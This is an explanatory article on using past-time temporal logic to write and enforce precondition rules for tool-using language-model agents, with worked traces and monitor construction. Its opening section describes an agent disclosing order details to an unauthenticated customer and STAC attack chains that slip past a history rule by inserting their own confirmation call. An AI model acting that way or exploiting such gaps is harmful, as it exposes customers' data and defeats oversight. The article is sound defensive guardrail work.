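# Past-time temporal logic for rules on what an agent must do before it acts

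## Tool calls, histories and the past-time operators

Past-time temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what has happened in a sequence of events. It combines true-or-false statements, such as "this event is a payment", with operators such as "once" (at some point up to now) and "since" (without a break from some earlier moment up to now). Logicians developed the operators in the 1950s and 1960s to study tense, and computer scientists later used them to specify how programs should behave. The operators are now also used to write rules for language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many rules for such agents permit an action only if something happened earlier. For example, an agent may be allowed to issue a refund only after an identity check, or to make a payment only while an approval is in force.

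### Why the same call can be harmless or harmful

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by giving it a list of tools, which are functions that do things such as look up an order or move money. The model makes a tool call by writing a tool's name and arguments in an agreed format. A surrounding program then parses the text, runs the function and adds the output to the text that the model receives at its next step.

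*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, a test suite for customer-service agents. A customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and supplies an order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. The agent, running under a guardrail called DynaGuard, called the tool for order details straight away and disclosed them to a person it had not authenticated. The same call with the same arguments would have followed the policy if the agent had first completed a successful identity lookup for the customer who owns the order. A check that uses only the tool's name and arguments must therefore allow both calls or block both.

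In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out that a transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. They replayed recorded attacks from STAC, a collection of 483 chains of calls in which each step before the last looks benign, and checked them against rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". One chain contains an export with no approval anywhere in the log, and the rule raises an alarm. Another consists of a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and then the deletion. The rule raises no alarm because a confirmation precedes the deletion. This is a miss, since every chain in STAC is an attack and the confirmation was itself one of the calls in the chain. A rule about history is therefore only as reliable as the events chosen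 to count as evidence.

Not every rule needs history. A cap on the amount of a transfer depends only on the current call, and a ban on abusive messages depends on the meaning of free text, which Kekatos and colleagues say this kind of checking cannot handle. Other rules need facts that the history may not contain. One τ-bench policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and Kamath and colleagues enforce it by querying the shop's records, since the agent may never have looked up the order's payment details. The operators below express whether one event came before another and whether anything happened between them. Rules that require matching particular customers and payees, or counting hours, need extensions of these operators.

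### Events, traces and two kinds of requirement

Take a customer-service agent with five tools. The tool verify checks a customer's identity, approve obtains an approval for payment, revoke withdraws that approval, pay sends money, and close ends the case. An event is one recorded step of the agent's run, here a tool call or its result. A trace is the finite, ordered sequence of events in one run, and a prefix is the part of the trace that has happened so far. The example run has seven events:

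verify, approve, revoke, pay, approve, pay, pay

Every call in this history succeeds, so one event per call is enough, and the positions run from 1 to 7. (Most papers count from 0, which makes no real difference.) When the agent makes its first payment, the prefix is verify, approve, revoke, pay.

A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each event. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) build propositions from tests that a program can decide without using a model: whether the agent has invoked a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, and whether the number of calls so far is within a bound. The example needs only five propositions, which have the same names as the tools. "Pay" is true only at positions 4, 6 and 7.

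A monitor is a program that reads events one by one and reports whether a rule is kept. How soon it can report anything definite depends on the rule. Suppose the agent may pay only while an approval stands. The example run breaks this rule at position 4, right after the revocation, and the new approval at position 5 does not undo the violation. Rules like this are called safety properties, because every violation can be detected at some finite point and no later event can repair it. Formally, every infinite sequence that violates a safety property has a finite prefix whose continuations all violate it too (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2021, *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL*).

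Now suppose the agent must close the case before the run ends. After seven events it has not done so, yet an eighth event could still put this right. This is an obligation, a requirement that something must still happen before the run ends. No single event in the run is the violation; there is only a debt, which becomes a failure if the session stops. Xiao and colleagues accordingly separate a rule that a prefix violates for good from one that it violates only for the time being, and they block an action only in the permanent case. (Kekatos and colleagues use "obligation" more broadly, for all of their rules, including those that demand an earlier approval.)

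### The future-time operators

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls temporal logic the dominant specification language in work on verifying language-model agents. The usual variety is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which describes the order of events along a single sequence. Its standard operators look forward. LTLf is the version for finite traces, and it judges a formula at the first event. With A and B standing for any formulas, the operators have these meanings at position i:

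- "next A" (X) is true if there is a position i + 1 and A is true there;
- "eventually A" (F) is true if A is true at i or at some later position;
- "always A" (G) is true if A is true at i and at every later position;
- "A until B" (U) is true if B is true at some position j, with j at or after i, and A is true at every position from i up to but not including j;
- "A weak-until B" (W) is true if "A until B" is true, or if A is true at every position from i to the end of the trace.

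At position 3 of the example, "next pay" is true. At position 7, any formula of the form "next p" is false because the trace has no eighth event. The two versions of until have different truth values at position 4. No revocation occurs from there on, but the agent never closes the case, so "not revoke until close" is false while "not revoke weak-until close" is true.

### The past-time operators

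The past-time operators mirror these. The definitions below are those of De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, with the count starting at 1. At position i of a trace:

- "yesterday A" (Y) is true if i is greater than 1 and A is true at position i − 1;
- "once A" (O) is true if A is true at some position j with 1 ≤ j ≤ i;
- "historically A" (H) is true if A is true at every position j with 1 ≤ j ≤ i;
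- "A since B" (S) is true if there is a position j with 1 ≤ j ≤ i such that B is true at j, and A is true at every position k with j < k ≤ i.

The operators' names vary more than their meanings. The yesterday operator is called "before" in De Giacomo and colleagues' paper, "pre" in the monitoring tool *Reelay* (2026) and "prev_state" in Forge, a language for modelling systems that change over time. In both Reelay and Forge, "once" includes the current event, so "once pay" is already true at the first payment.

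"Since" needs the closest reading because it requires B at position j but requires A only afterwards. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a robot that has stayed in clean areas since its decontamination. The robot may have been in a dirty area at the moment of decontamination, but it must have been in a clean area at every later event, up to and including the present one. If B was true several times, A needs to have held since only one of them. It is enough to check the latest, because that leaves the shortest stretch over which A has to hold.

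The first event has no predecessor, so "yesterday A" is false there for every A, even a formula that is always true. The order of "not" and "yesterday" therefore matters at position 1, where "not yesterday revoke" is true but "yesterday not revoke" is false. At every later position the two have the same truth value. Cimatti and colleagues also list a weak yesterday, which differs from the ordinary one only in being true at the first event. At position 1, "once A" and "historically A" have the same truth value as A, and "A since B" has the truth value of B, because there are no positions between j and the present where A could fail.

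Two of the other operators, "once" and "historically", can be defined from "since" and negation. "Once B" is "true since B", where "true" is a formula that holds at every position, so the only remaining condition is that B holds at some position j at or before i. "Historically A" is "not once not A", which means that A has not failed at any position up to now. The same construction defines "eventually" from "until", and "always" from "eventually". De Giacomo and colleagues' grammar includes "yesterday" as a separate primitive.

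A past-time formula and its future-time counterpart can look almost alike but mean different things. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a formula describing a robot that is in a decontaminated room and once got a permit to enter it. If "once" is replaced with "eventually", the formula describes a robot that is in the room now and will get its permit later.

The truth of a past-time formula at position i depends only on the first i events, so nothing the agent does later can change it. Later events can change the truth of a future-time formula. For example, "eventually close" is false at position 1 of the seven-event run but would become true there if the agent closed the case at position 8. The conventions for judging a whole trace reflect this difference. De Giacomo and colleagues judge a pure-past formula, one whose temporal operators all look backward, at the last event of the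 trace, whereas LTLf formulas are judged at the first. While the agent is still running, the last event so far is the current one, so a pure-past formula is judged there.

Past-time operators can also replace state that code would otherwise have to maintain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the example of a rule that forbids data access in any state where the agent is not authenticated. The rule needs no past-time operator only because code sets the proposition "authenticated" at login and keeps it set. The formula "once verify" derives the same fact from the event log. Forge's documentation lists this among the reasons for having past-time operators, which sometimes spare modelers from adding extra state.

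### Four formulas on the example run

The table gives the truth of four formulas at each position of the example. The last one groups as "(not revoke) since approve".

| Position | Event | once verify | yesterday approve | historically not revoke | not revoke since approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify | true | false | true | false |
| 2 | approve | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | revoke | true | true | false | false |
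| 4 | pay | true | false | false | false |
| 5 | approve | true | false | false | true |
| 6 | pay | true | true | false | true |
| 7 | pay | true | false | false | true |

Under a policy of paying only while an approval stands, the payment at position 4 is wrong and those at 6 and 7 are right. Only the last column matches this. "Once verify" is true from the first event onward, so it is true at all three payments. "Historically not revoke" becomes false with the revocation at position 3 and stays false even after a new approval. "Yesterday approve" is true at position 6 but false at position 7, because the event just before position 7 is another payment.

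In the last column, the formula is true at position 7 because there is an approval at position 5 and neither of the events after it is a revocation. The approval at position 2 no longer counts, since a revocation follows it at position 3. At position 4 that is the only approval so far, so the formula is false. The column also shows a limit of the formula. The single approval at position 5 covers two payments, and would cover any number of further payments until a revocation. If each payment is supposed to use up its approval, the rule needs a different formula.

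"Yesterday" is also fragile because it depends on what the log counts as an event. Xiao and colleagues attach each tool's result to the record of the call, so each action by the agent takes up exactly one position. If the log listed results as separate events, the event just before the payment at position 6 would be the result of the approval, and "yesterday approve" would become false even though the agent had behaved the same way. Kekatos and colleagues drop read-only calls before checking, which shortens the four-call deletion chain to two events. "Not revoke since approve" has the same truth value at each payment under any of these conventions, as long as the log keeps every approval and revocation in order.

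### Where the operators come from

The philosopher Arthur Prior started modern temporal logic. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, recounts that Prior's wife Mary remembered him waking her one night in 1953 to say that one could make "a formalised tense logic". His 1957 book *Time and Modality* had one operator for "sometime in the past" and one for "sometime in the future". Hans Kamp added since and until in his 1968 doctoral dissertation. Kamp's versions were strict, meaning that they leave out the present moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) notes that philosophers still prefer this reading, while computer scientists usually include the present. The choice can change whether a formula is true. On the strict reading, "not revoke since approve" is true at position 3 of the example, where the approval is revoked, because only the events between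 the approval and the present count.

Amir Pnueli's 1977 proposal to use temporal logic to study programs included only future operators. These were enough to describe whole computations from their starting point, and a later theorem showed that past operators add no expressive power to formulas evaluated there. In *The Glory of the Past* (1985), Orna Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Lenore Zuck argued for restoring past operators because they make some specifications easier and more natural to write. Reynolds continued the argument in *More Past Glories* (2000). But past operators received little study, which Markey, in *Past is for Free*, attributes to theorists' preference for a minimal set of operators. Widely used verification tools such as Spin and Cadence SMV did not accept them. Forge's documentation still introduces them under the heading "Rarely Used, but Sometimes Useful".

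The argument from minimality is sound for a formula evaluated at the first event of a complete run. It is weaker for a program that must decide about a call during a run, when it is natural to evaluate the formula at the latest event. Interest in past operators has revived, but mainly because of the cost of turning formulas into automata. De Giacomo and colleagues set out to treat pure-past formulas as a specification language in their own right, whereas earlier authors had used them as a technical device in proofs. In *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe pure-past LTL as an even simpler alternative to LTLf that has emerged only recently.

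## Writing a precondition rule with "once" and "since"

A precondition rule has the form "always (action implies condition)", where the condition is a pure-past formula. For example, "always (pay implies once verify)" means that whenever the agent makes a payment, it has verified the customer by then. "Implies" is the ordinary logical connective, so the implication is true at every event that is not a payment, and a run without payments satisfies every precondition rule for payments. The only forward-looking operator is the "always" at the front, which requires the implication to hold at each event. To enforce the rule, a program evaluates the condition each time the model proposes a payment and refuses the call if the condition is false.

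The form is older than language-model agents. *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) uses it in Declare, a language of rule templates for business processes. The paper divides a rule into an activation, which triggers it, and a target, which must then be true. In a precondition rule, the activation is the action and the target is the past condition. Di Ciccio and Montali note that this division is not part of a formula's logical meaning, since an equivalent formula may not show it. Keeping the form is useful in practice because it shows which call to refuse.

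An author can write each condition on an action as a separate rule, because "pay implies A" and "pay implies B" are both true exactly when "pay implies (A and B)" is true. The table gives six conditions on payments and their results on the example run: verify, approve, revoke, pay, approve, pay, pay. The result for the time limit assumes that the events are two minutes apart.

| Rule in English | Condition at each payment | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 7 |
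|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only after verifying the customer | once verify | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Pay only while an approval stands | not revoke since approve | refused | allowed | allowed |
| Use each approval for one payment | yesterday (not (revoke or pay) since approve) | refused | allowed | refused |
| Never pay after closing the case | historically not close | allowed | allowed | allowed |
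| Verify, then approve, then pay | once (approve and once verify) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Pay within ten minutes of verifying | once within 10 minutes verify | allowed | allowed | refused |

### A prerequisite, looking back and looking ahead

The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, contains a typical prerequisite. At the start of a conversation, the agent must look up the customer's user id by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied the id. The past-time condition is "once verify", but whoever writes the rule must still define what makes "verify" true. Under this policy, only a lookup by the agent can make it true.

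The usual future-time version is "not pay, weak-until verify". Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common requirements, gives this form for "S precedes P". Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use it for a travel agent that must check the distance of a route before booking a train or a flight. The rule uses weak until because, with ordinary until, a run in which the agent never verified anyone would break the rule even if it never paid anyone.

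The past-time and future-time rules hold on exactly the same traces. If the agent never verifies the customer, "once verify" is false at every event, so the past-time rule holds if and only if there are no payments. The weak-until formula holds under the same condition, because without a verification "not pay" must be true throughout. If the first verification is at position k, "once verify" is false before k and true from k onward, so the past-time rule holds if and only if no payment comes before k. The weak-until formula again holds under the same condition.

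Declare's template for a prerequisite therefore appears in both forms. Di Ciccio and Montali define it with "once", and *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) defines it with weak until. The 2024 paper adds that checking events up to the first occurrence of the restricted action is enough to find a failure. If the first payment passes, all later payments pass too, because "once verify" stays true from then on.

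The two rules are interchangeable only when evaluated at the first event. At position 4 of the example, "always (pay implies once verify)" is true because the verification at position 1 counts. "Not pay, weak-until verify" is false there because position 4 is a payment and the earlier verification doesn't count. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, call agreement at the first event "initial equivalence".

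The difference matters in their example of an alarm. "Always (alarm implies once problem)" means that the alarm never rings without cause. Suppose the alarm also has a reset button, and the rule should apply afresh after every reset. Putting "always (reset implies ...)" around the rule is not enough, because a problem from before the reset still makes "once problem" true. Replacing the inner rule with "not alarm, weak-until problem" corrects the formula, because weak until starts at the reset and only later problems count. Laroussinie and colleagues instead add an operator, "now", that cuts off everything before the current event. "Since" is also enough for this rule, because "always (alarm implies (not reset since problem))" requires a problem with no reset after it.

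### An approval that can be revoked

The condition for a revocable approval has the same form as the one for the alarm with a reset button, with revocations in place of resets. It is "not revoke since approve", and in the example run it is true at exactly the payments that should be allowed.

In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) uses such a condition for software development. One agent tests a patch and another decides whether to merge it. One part of the merge condition requires that the test status has not been "failed" since it was "passed". Another part checks that the tested patch is the one now up for merging, because "since" alone would let a result for an old version justify merging a new one. The agents run separately, so a failure report may still be on its way when the second agent decides. Bollig's rule uses only the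 reports that have reached that agent, so a team that wants to wait for all tests must add that step to the workflow.

The future-time version for payments has two parts:

(not pay, weak-until approve) and always (revoke implies (not pay, weak-until approve))

The first part covers the stretch before any approval, and the second covers the stretch after each revocation. Specification Patterns lists the second part's form as "absence after Q until R". That pattern alone would allow a run that consists of a single unapproved payment, because the run contains no revocation.

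With both parts, the future-time version holds on the same traces as "always (pay implies (not revoke since approve))". A payment breaks the past-time rule if there has been no approval at all, which breaks the first part, or if there has been a revocation since the latest approval, which breaks the second. Conversely, a payment that breaks either part has no approval in force, so it also breaks the past-time rule. In the example, the revocation at position 3 bans payments until the approval at position 5, so the payment at position 4 breaks the rule.

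### Single use, and whether the current event counts

In the table, the revocable approval at position 5 covers both later payments. To make each approval good for only one payment, an author might write "always (pay implies (not pay since approve))". This rule forbids every payment, because "since" includes the current event, and "not pay" is false at a payment. The "since" formula could still be true if the current event were an approval, but it is a payment.

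The remedy is to evaluate the condition on the strict past, the history without the current event. Putting "yesterday" in front does this. The rule for single use, with revocation included, is:

always (pay implies yesterday (not (revoke or pay) since approve))

For the payment at position 4, the program evaluates the condition inside "yesterday" at position 3. The latest approval is at position 2, but position 3 is a revocation, so the condition is false and the payment is refused. For the payment at position 6, the program evaluates the condition at position 5, which is an approval, so the condition is true. For the payment at position 7, it evaluates the condition at position 6. The latest approval is still at position 5, but position 6 is a payment, so the condition is false.

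Without the revocations, this rule is Declare's "alternate precedence" template. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* that the template requires an earlier y for every x, with no other x in between. Di Ciccio and Montali apply it to university admissions, where each evaluation of a candidate needs a new registration. Approvals do not accumulate under this rule. In the run approve, approve, pay, pay, the second payment violates the rule because a payment has occurred since the latest approval. If two approvals should permit two payments, the rule needs a counter.

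Systems for checking agents differ on whether the history includes the proposed call. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a guide to writing rules for agents on Amazon's cloud service, includes it. One of the guide's examples forbids a transfer within a minute of the last completed one. The guide warns that if the rule looked for earlier transfer requests instead, each request would match itself and the agent could never make a transfer. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which checks tool calls against rules in the proof language Lean, keeps the proposed call separate from the history. The "Before" rules of Kamath and colleagues likewise count only calls at strictly earlier times. The rule "not pay since approve" therefore allows one payment per approval if the history leaves out the proposed call, but blocks every payment if the history includes it.

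Counting the current event can also make a rule too weak. Suppose the agent may pay more than $1,000 only if it has made a payment before. A large payment is also a payment, so "large payment implies once pay" is true in every run and blocks nothing. The rule needs "yesterday once pay", which counts only earlier events. Adding "yesterday" to "pay implies once verify" makes no difference as long as no event is both a payment and a verification. The catalogue page *Precedence Chain Property Pattern* warns of this kind of overlap in formalisms that describe states, where one state can satisfy both the enabling condition and the first step that it enables.

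Future-time formulas that look alike can differ in the same detail. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995) pair "always (problem implies once cause)" with "not (not cause until problem)". If the first cause and the first problem occur at the same event, and "once" includes the current event, the past-time formula accepts the run but the future-time formula rejects it. Markey avoids this mismatch by writing "not (not request until (grant and not request))", which allows a request and a grant at the same event.

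Rules that use "yesterday" can also go wrong at the first event of a run, where any formula beginning with "yesterday" is false under the usual definition. In slides on the logic with "now", *Temporal logic with forgettable past*, Markey gives a strict version of the rule that a paper must be submitted before it is accepted: "accepted and yesterday historically not submit" is never true. The slides equate this with "not (not submit until accepted)", but the past-time formula allows an acceptance at the first event, while the until formula forbids it. "Always (accepted implies yesterday once submit)" forbids it too. A rule that allows at most one payment, by contrast, should allow a payment at the first event. "Pay implies not yesterday once pay" does, whereas "pay implies yesterday historically not pay" blocks it.

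### An action forbidden for good

The agent may never pay on a case after closing it. In past-time logic, this rule is "always (pay implies historically not close)". In future-time logic, it is "always (close implies always not pay)". Each formula is false exactly when some payment comes after some closing, so they hold on the same traces. Declare has a separate template for each, "not precedence" for the past-time version and "not response" for the future-time version. A payment activates "not precedence", while a closing activates "not response".

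Anand and colleagues write a rule of this kind for their travel agent. If a distance check returns less than 500 km, the agent may not book a flight on that route for the rest of the run. They track each route separately because otherwise one short trip would block flights on every route. The past-time form would be "flight booking implies historically not short distance" for each route.

This form of rule is easy to confuse with revocation, because an English policy that forbids payment "after approval has been withdrawn" can mean two things. If it forbids payment forever, the condition is "historically not revoke". If a new approval restores the permission, the condition is "not revoke since approve".

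### An ordered chain

Suppose the agent must verify the customer, then obtain approval, and only then pay. "Once verify and once approve" requires both steps but not their order. AWS uses this form deliberately, for two prerequisites that may finish in either order. To fix the order, one "once" has to go inside the other:

always (pay implies once (approve and once verify))

The alternative is to write one rule for each link, "always (pay implies once approve)" and "always (approve implies once verify)". AWS builds its chains this way. Any run that satisfies both link rules also satisfies the nested rule, because some approval precedes each payment and some verification precedes that approval. But a run can satisfy the nested rule and still break a link rule. In the run "approve, verify, approve, pay", the nested rule holds because the second approval follows the verification, but the first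 approval breaks the second link rule because no verification precedes it.

The two versions therefore agree on runs in which no approval comes before the first verification. All runs meet this condition if a program enforces the rule for approvals and does not record a refused approval as an approval. The nested rule is enough if a premature approval is harmless as long as nobody relies on it. The link rules suit policies that forbid early approval itself, for instance because a manager would see the details of an unverified customer. They also stop the agent one step sooner.

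If a chain rule also has to respect revocation, the nested form becomes "not revoke since (approve and once verify)". This requires that the agent obtained an approval after verifying the customer and that the approval is still in force. An author can also split the condition into "once (approve and once verify)" and "not revoke since approve", which are both true at the same events as the nested form. Different approvals may satisfy the two parts, but the later one always satisfies both, because a verification precedes it and no revocation follows it.

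A chain written as a precondition does not require the agent to complete it. Kamath and colleagues have a separate predicate, "Seq", for calls that must happen in order. For a sequence of three calls, they combine three pairs: first and second, second and third, first and third. If each pair requires only that some call of one kind precede some call of the other, repeated calls can satisfy all three pairs without following the sequence. Suppose the required order is verify, approve, pay, and the run is approve, verify, pay, approve. The verification precedes the second approval, the first approval precedes the payment, and the verification precedes the payment, but no approval occurs between the verification and the payment. The nested "once" formula is false at that payment because it requires a single approval that comes after a verification and before the payment.

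### A prerequisite that expires

The operators so far depend on the positions of events, not their clock times. An author could require a verification at one of the last three events by applying "yesterday" to "verify" once, twice and three times and joining the results with "or", but three events may take a second or a day. A limit in minutes needs a timestamp on each event and an operator with a time window. "Once within 10 minutes verify" is true at position i if a verification occurs at some position j, at or before i, and the two events are at most ten minutes apart. If consecutive events in the example are two minutes apart, the payments come 6, 10 and 12 minutes after the verification, so only the last one fails.

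AWS offers such windows on both "once" and "since", as do Sankar and colleagues. With "since", the window limits how old the starting event can be. "Not revoke since within 10 minutes approve" requires an approval no more than ten minutes old and no revocation after it. Only the latest approval matters, as it does without a window.

Windows and the strict past can combine badly. Suppose an author adds a ten-minute limit to the single-use rule like this:

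always (pay implies yesterday (not (revoke or pay) since within 10 minutes approve))

The program evaluates everything after "yesterday" at the previous event and measures the ten minutes from that event. If the agent obtains an approval at noon, does nothing for an hour and then pays, the previous event is the approval, so its measured age is zero. The rule therefore allows the payment, even though the approval expired 50 minutes earlier. To measure from the payment, the author can leave the window out of the "yesterday" part and add "once within 10 minutes approve" as a second condition on the payment.

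When a rule limits the time between consecutive steps, the total delay can also be longer than it may appear. In AWS's example, each of the two later steps must begin within five minutes of the previous step's completion. By the time of the transfer, the first result may be almost ten minutes old, plus however long the middle call took. If the first result has to be fresh, the transfer needs a separate condition on that result's age.

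### Requests and successful results

Every call in the example run succeeds, but a failed identity check is also a call to verify. If the proposition "verify" is true whenever the agent calls the tool, a failed check will allow payments. The prerequisite should be "once verify succeeded", where "verify succeeded" is true only when the tool returns a positive result. AWS's guide treats requests, responses and errors as separate events for this purpose. Changing "request" to "response" in a rule changes its meaning from "the agent asked for a transfer in the last five minutes" to "a transfer went through in the last five minutes". Even a response may not be enough if a tool can run without error and report that the customer's identity does not match. Kamath and colleagues' "Before" rules can therefore also test the earlier call's output.

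The choice is harder for events that use up a permission. AWS's single-use rule allows a transfer if no transfer has completed since the approval. This avoids self-refusal without "yesterday", because the proposed transfer has not yet completed. However, if the agent sends a second transfer before the first is logged as completed, the second also satisfies the formula. AWS tells users that results reach the log after a short delay, and advises waiting for the approval's result before sending the transfer.

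Sankar and colleagues treat a single-use permission as used when their system sends the call to the tool. If the outcome is unknown, for example after a lost connection, the permission stays used and the system does not retry the call automatically. This prevents the double payment, but a payment that fails for a technical reason may then need a new approval. That seems better than risking a second payment. For similar reasons, a rule should probably count an event that grants permission only when it succeeds, but count an event that takes permission away as soon as it is requested.

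Rule writers also have to decide how to count refused calls. Suppose the agent holds an approval but has not verified the customer, and the prerequisite rule blocks its payment. If the log records the attempt as a payment, the approval counts as used under the single-use rule even though no money moved, and the agent has to request another after verifying the customer. AWS avoids this by logging a denied request as an error, which does not count under the rules for completed transfers. Its guide also uses these errors in a rule that blocks transfers for three minutes after the agent is denied a balance lookup.

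## Checking a past-time rule as each call arrives

The most direct way to check a precondition rule is to keep the whole log and search it whenever the agent proposes a call. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) describe such a checker for American medical-privacy law in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. They designed it for audits after the fact, but it can also run at each new event if the policy refers only to past events and needs no human judgement, and if someone supplies all the relevant past logs. Kamath and colleagues also keep a list of every call's inputs and outputs and the state of the tools, and the list gets longer with each step.

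A program can check rules that use only "yesterday", "once", "historically" and "since" without storing a log. It processes each event once, discards it and carries a few bits forward to the next.

### Looking one step back

The saving follows from the definitions of the operators. Suppose "A since B" is true at position i. Then B is true at some position j ≤ i, and A is true at every position after j up to i. If j = i, B is true at i. If j < i, A is true at i, and "A since B" is also true at i − 1, with the same j.

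The reasoning also works in the other direction. If B is true now, "A since B" is true because j can be i. If A is true now and "A since B" was true at the previous event, the j that worked there still works. The current value of "A since B" therefore depends only on A now, B now and its own previous value. Similar arguments give an update rule for each operator, where "before" means at the previous event:

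- "yesterday A" now = A before
- "once A" now = A now, or "once A" before
- "historically A" now = A now, and "historically A" before
- "A since B" now = B now, or both A now and "A since B" before

No event comes before the first one, so the program needs starting values. It uses "true" for "historically A" and "false" for the other three. With these values, the rules give the right results at position 1.

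Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, used these rules at NASA's Ames Research Center to check running programs for errors. Their rule for "yesterday", which they call "previously", differs at the first event, where "previously A" has the current value of A. They reasoned that monitoring may start at any point in a process, and that the best guess about what came before is that nothing was changing. If "previously" were always false at the first event, a gate would count as having been neither up nor down before it.

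That assumption suits a process already under way, but a checker for an agent usually starts when the run does. The assumption can also weaken a rule. Suppose a rule requires an earlier payment before any payment over $1,000, and expresses this as the condition "yesterday once pay". Under Havelund and Roşu's convention, a large payment at the first event satisfies this condition by itself.

### From a formula to a program

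Havelund and Roşu's generator takes a formula and writes a program that checks that formula alone. Adapted to the starting values above, the method has two steps of preparation:

1. List all the subformulas, with each one after its parts. "Revoke or pay" comes after "revoke" and "pay", for instance, and the whole rule comes last.
2. Reserve one bit for each temporal operator and give it its starting value. For "once", "historically" and "since", the bit holds the previous value of the formula itself. For "yesterday A", it holds the previous value of A.

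The program then does the following at each event:

1. Evaluate the propositions, such as "this event is a payment".
2. Go down the list and compute each subformula from its parts, using the stored bits where an update rule refers to the previous event.
3. Read the value of the last formula, "action implies condition". If it is false, this event breaks the rule.
4. Replace the stored bits with the new values.

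The program must keep the old values until it has finished checking the current event. In the single-use rule, "yesterday" refers to the previous value of a "since" formula. If the program has already overwritten that value with the one for the current payment, it finds "false" and refuses every payment. Havelund and Roşu avoid this by keeping two arrays, "pre" for the previous event and "now" for the current one, and copying "now" into "pre" after each event. The "always" at the front of the rule needs no bit, because their program reports a violation at each event where the rest of the formula is false.

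Checking each event takes one pass through the list, however many events came before it. Havelund and Roşu number the subformulas from 0 to m, so the two arrays take 2(m + 1) bits, and checking n events takes time proportional to n times m. The next event uses only the values that a temporal operator refers back to, so the program needs to keep only one bit per temporal operator. In their worked example, which has nine subformulas, this reduces the memory carried between events from nine bits to three.

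Each temporal operator needs one bit of memory, so Havelund and Roşu prefer a language with many operators to the minimal set that logicians favour. For example, they include an interval operator, which is true if approval has occurred and no revocation has occurred at that moment or since. Their translation of this operator into standard ones needs two, "previously" and "since".

Havelund and Roşu found that evaluating the propositions is the slow part, because the rest consists of operations on single bits. The difference is probably even larger for agents. Testing whether an event is a payment takes almost no time, but testing whether an order belongs to the customer may require a database query. They arrange the generated code as nested choices so that it can skip propositions that do not affect the result.

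A proposition can also fail to produce a value, for instance because a record is missing. If the program treats the failure as "false", then "not revoke" becomes true, and the missing record helps the payment pass the rule. Sankar and colleagues keep errors separate from false values and admit a call only if every relevant part of the rule evaluates without error. They also prove in Lean that, for every possible history, their evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula. Lean checks the proof when the developer builds the policy, so the check doesn't delay tool calls.

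The stored bits also make the program a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, a machine with finitely many states and exactly one next state for each event. Each combination of bits is a state, so b bits give at most 2^b states, and the update rules determine the next state. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, note that this compact form of the automaton can be built from a pure-past formula in linear time, whereas a version that lists every state can be exponentially larger than the formula. For a policy with 20 temporal operators, the checker stores at most 20 bits and never has to list the states, which could number 1,048,576.

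### The single-use rule on the example run

The rule that each approval covers one payment, with revocation included, is:

always (pay implies yesterday (not (revoke or pay) since approve))

The rule has two temporal operators, so the method reserves two bits. Both hold the previous value of the same formula, "not (revoke or pay) since approve", so the program can merge them. The merged bit is 1 when the agent has an approval that has not been revoked or used for a payment. An approval sets it to 1, a revocation or payment sets it to 0, and any other event leaves it unchanged.

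| Position | Event | Bit before | Result | Bit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify | 0 | no payment to check | 0 |
| 2 | approve | 0 | no payment to check | 1 |
| 3 | revoke | 1 | no payment to check | 0 |
| 4 | pay | 0 | breaks the rule | 0 |
| 5 | approve | 0 | no payment to check | 1 |
| 6 | pay | 1 | keeps the rule | 0 |
| 7 | pay | 0 | breaks the rule | 0 |

At position 6, "pay" is true, and "revoke" and "approve" are false. "Revoke or pay" is therefore true, and its negation is false. The "since" formula is also false, because there is no approval now and its left-hand side is false. "Yesterday" uses the stored value from position 5, which is 1, so the payment satisfies the rule. After this check, the program stores the "since" formula's new value, 0. At position 7, it reads that 0 and reports a violation.

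A programmer could write the same flag by hand, but whenever the rule changed, they would have to find and revise the code that sets and clears the flag.

### Deciding before the call runs

A monitor that only reports violations is of limited use for payments, since the money may be gone by the time of the report. The main version of Havelund and Roşu's monitor runs alongside the monitored program, possibly on another computer, and prints a message after a violation. They also describe monitoring code inside the program that raises an exception, so the program can recover or change course. For a tool-using agent, the check has to sit between the model and the tools, and every call must pass it before running.

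The gate evaluates the proposed call as if it were the next event, but puts the new bits in a temporary copy of its state. If every rule holds, the gate makes the copy its stored state and sends the call to the tool. If any rule fails, it refuses the call and discards the copy. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, similarly describes a monitor by a state, a function that decides and a function that updates the state. The description covers budgets as well as approvals, so the state can hold a number instead of a bit where a rule needs a counter.

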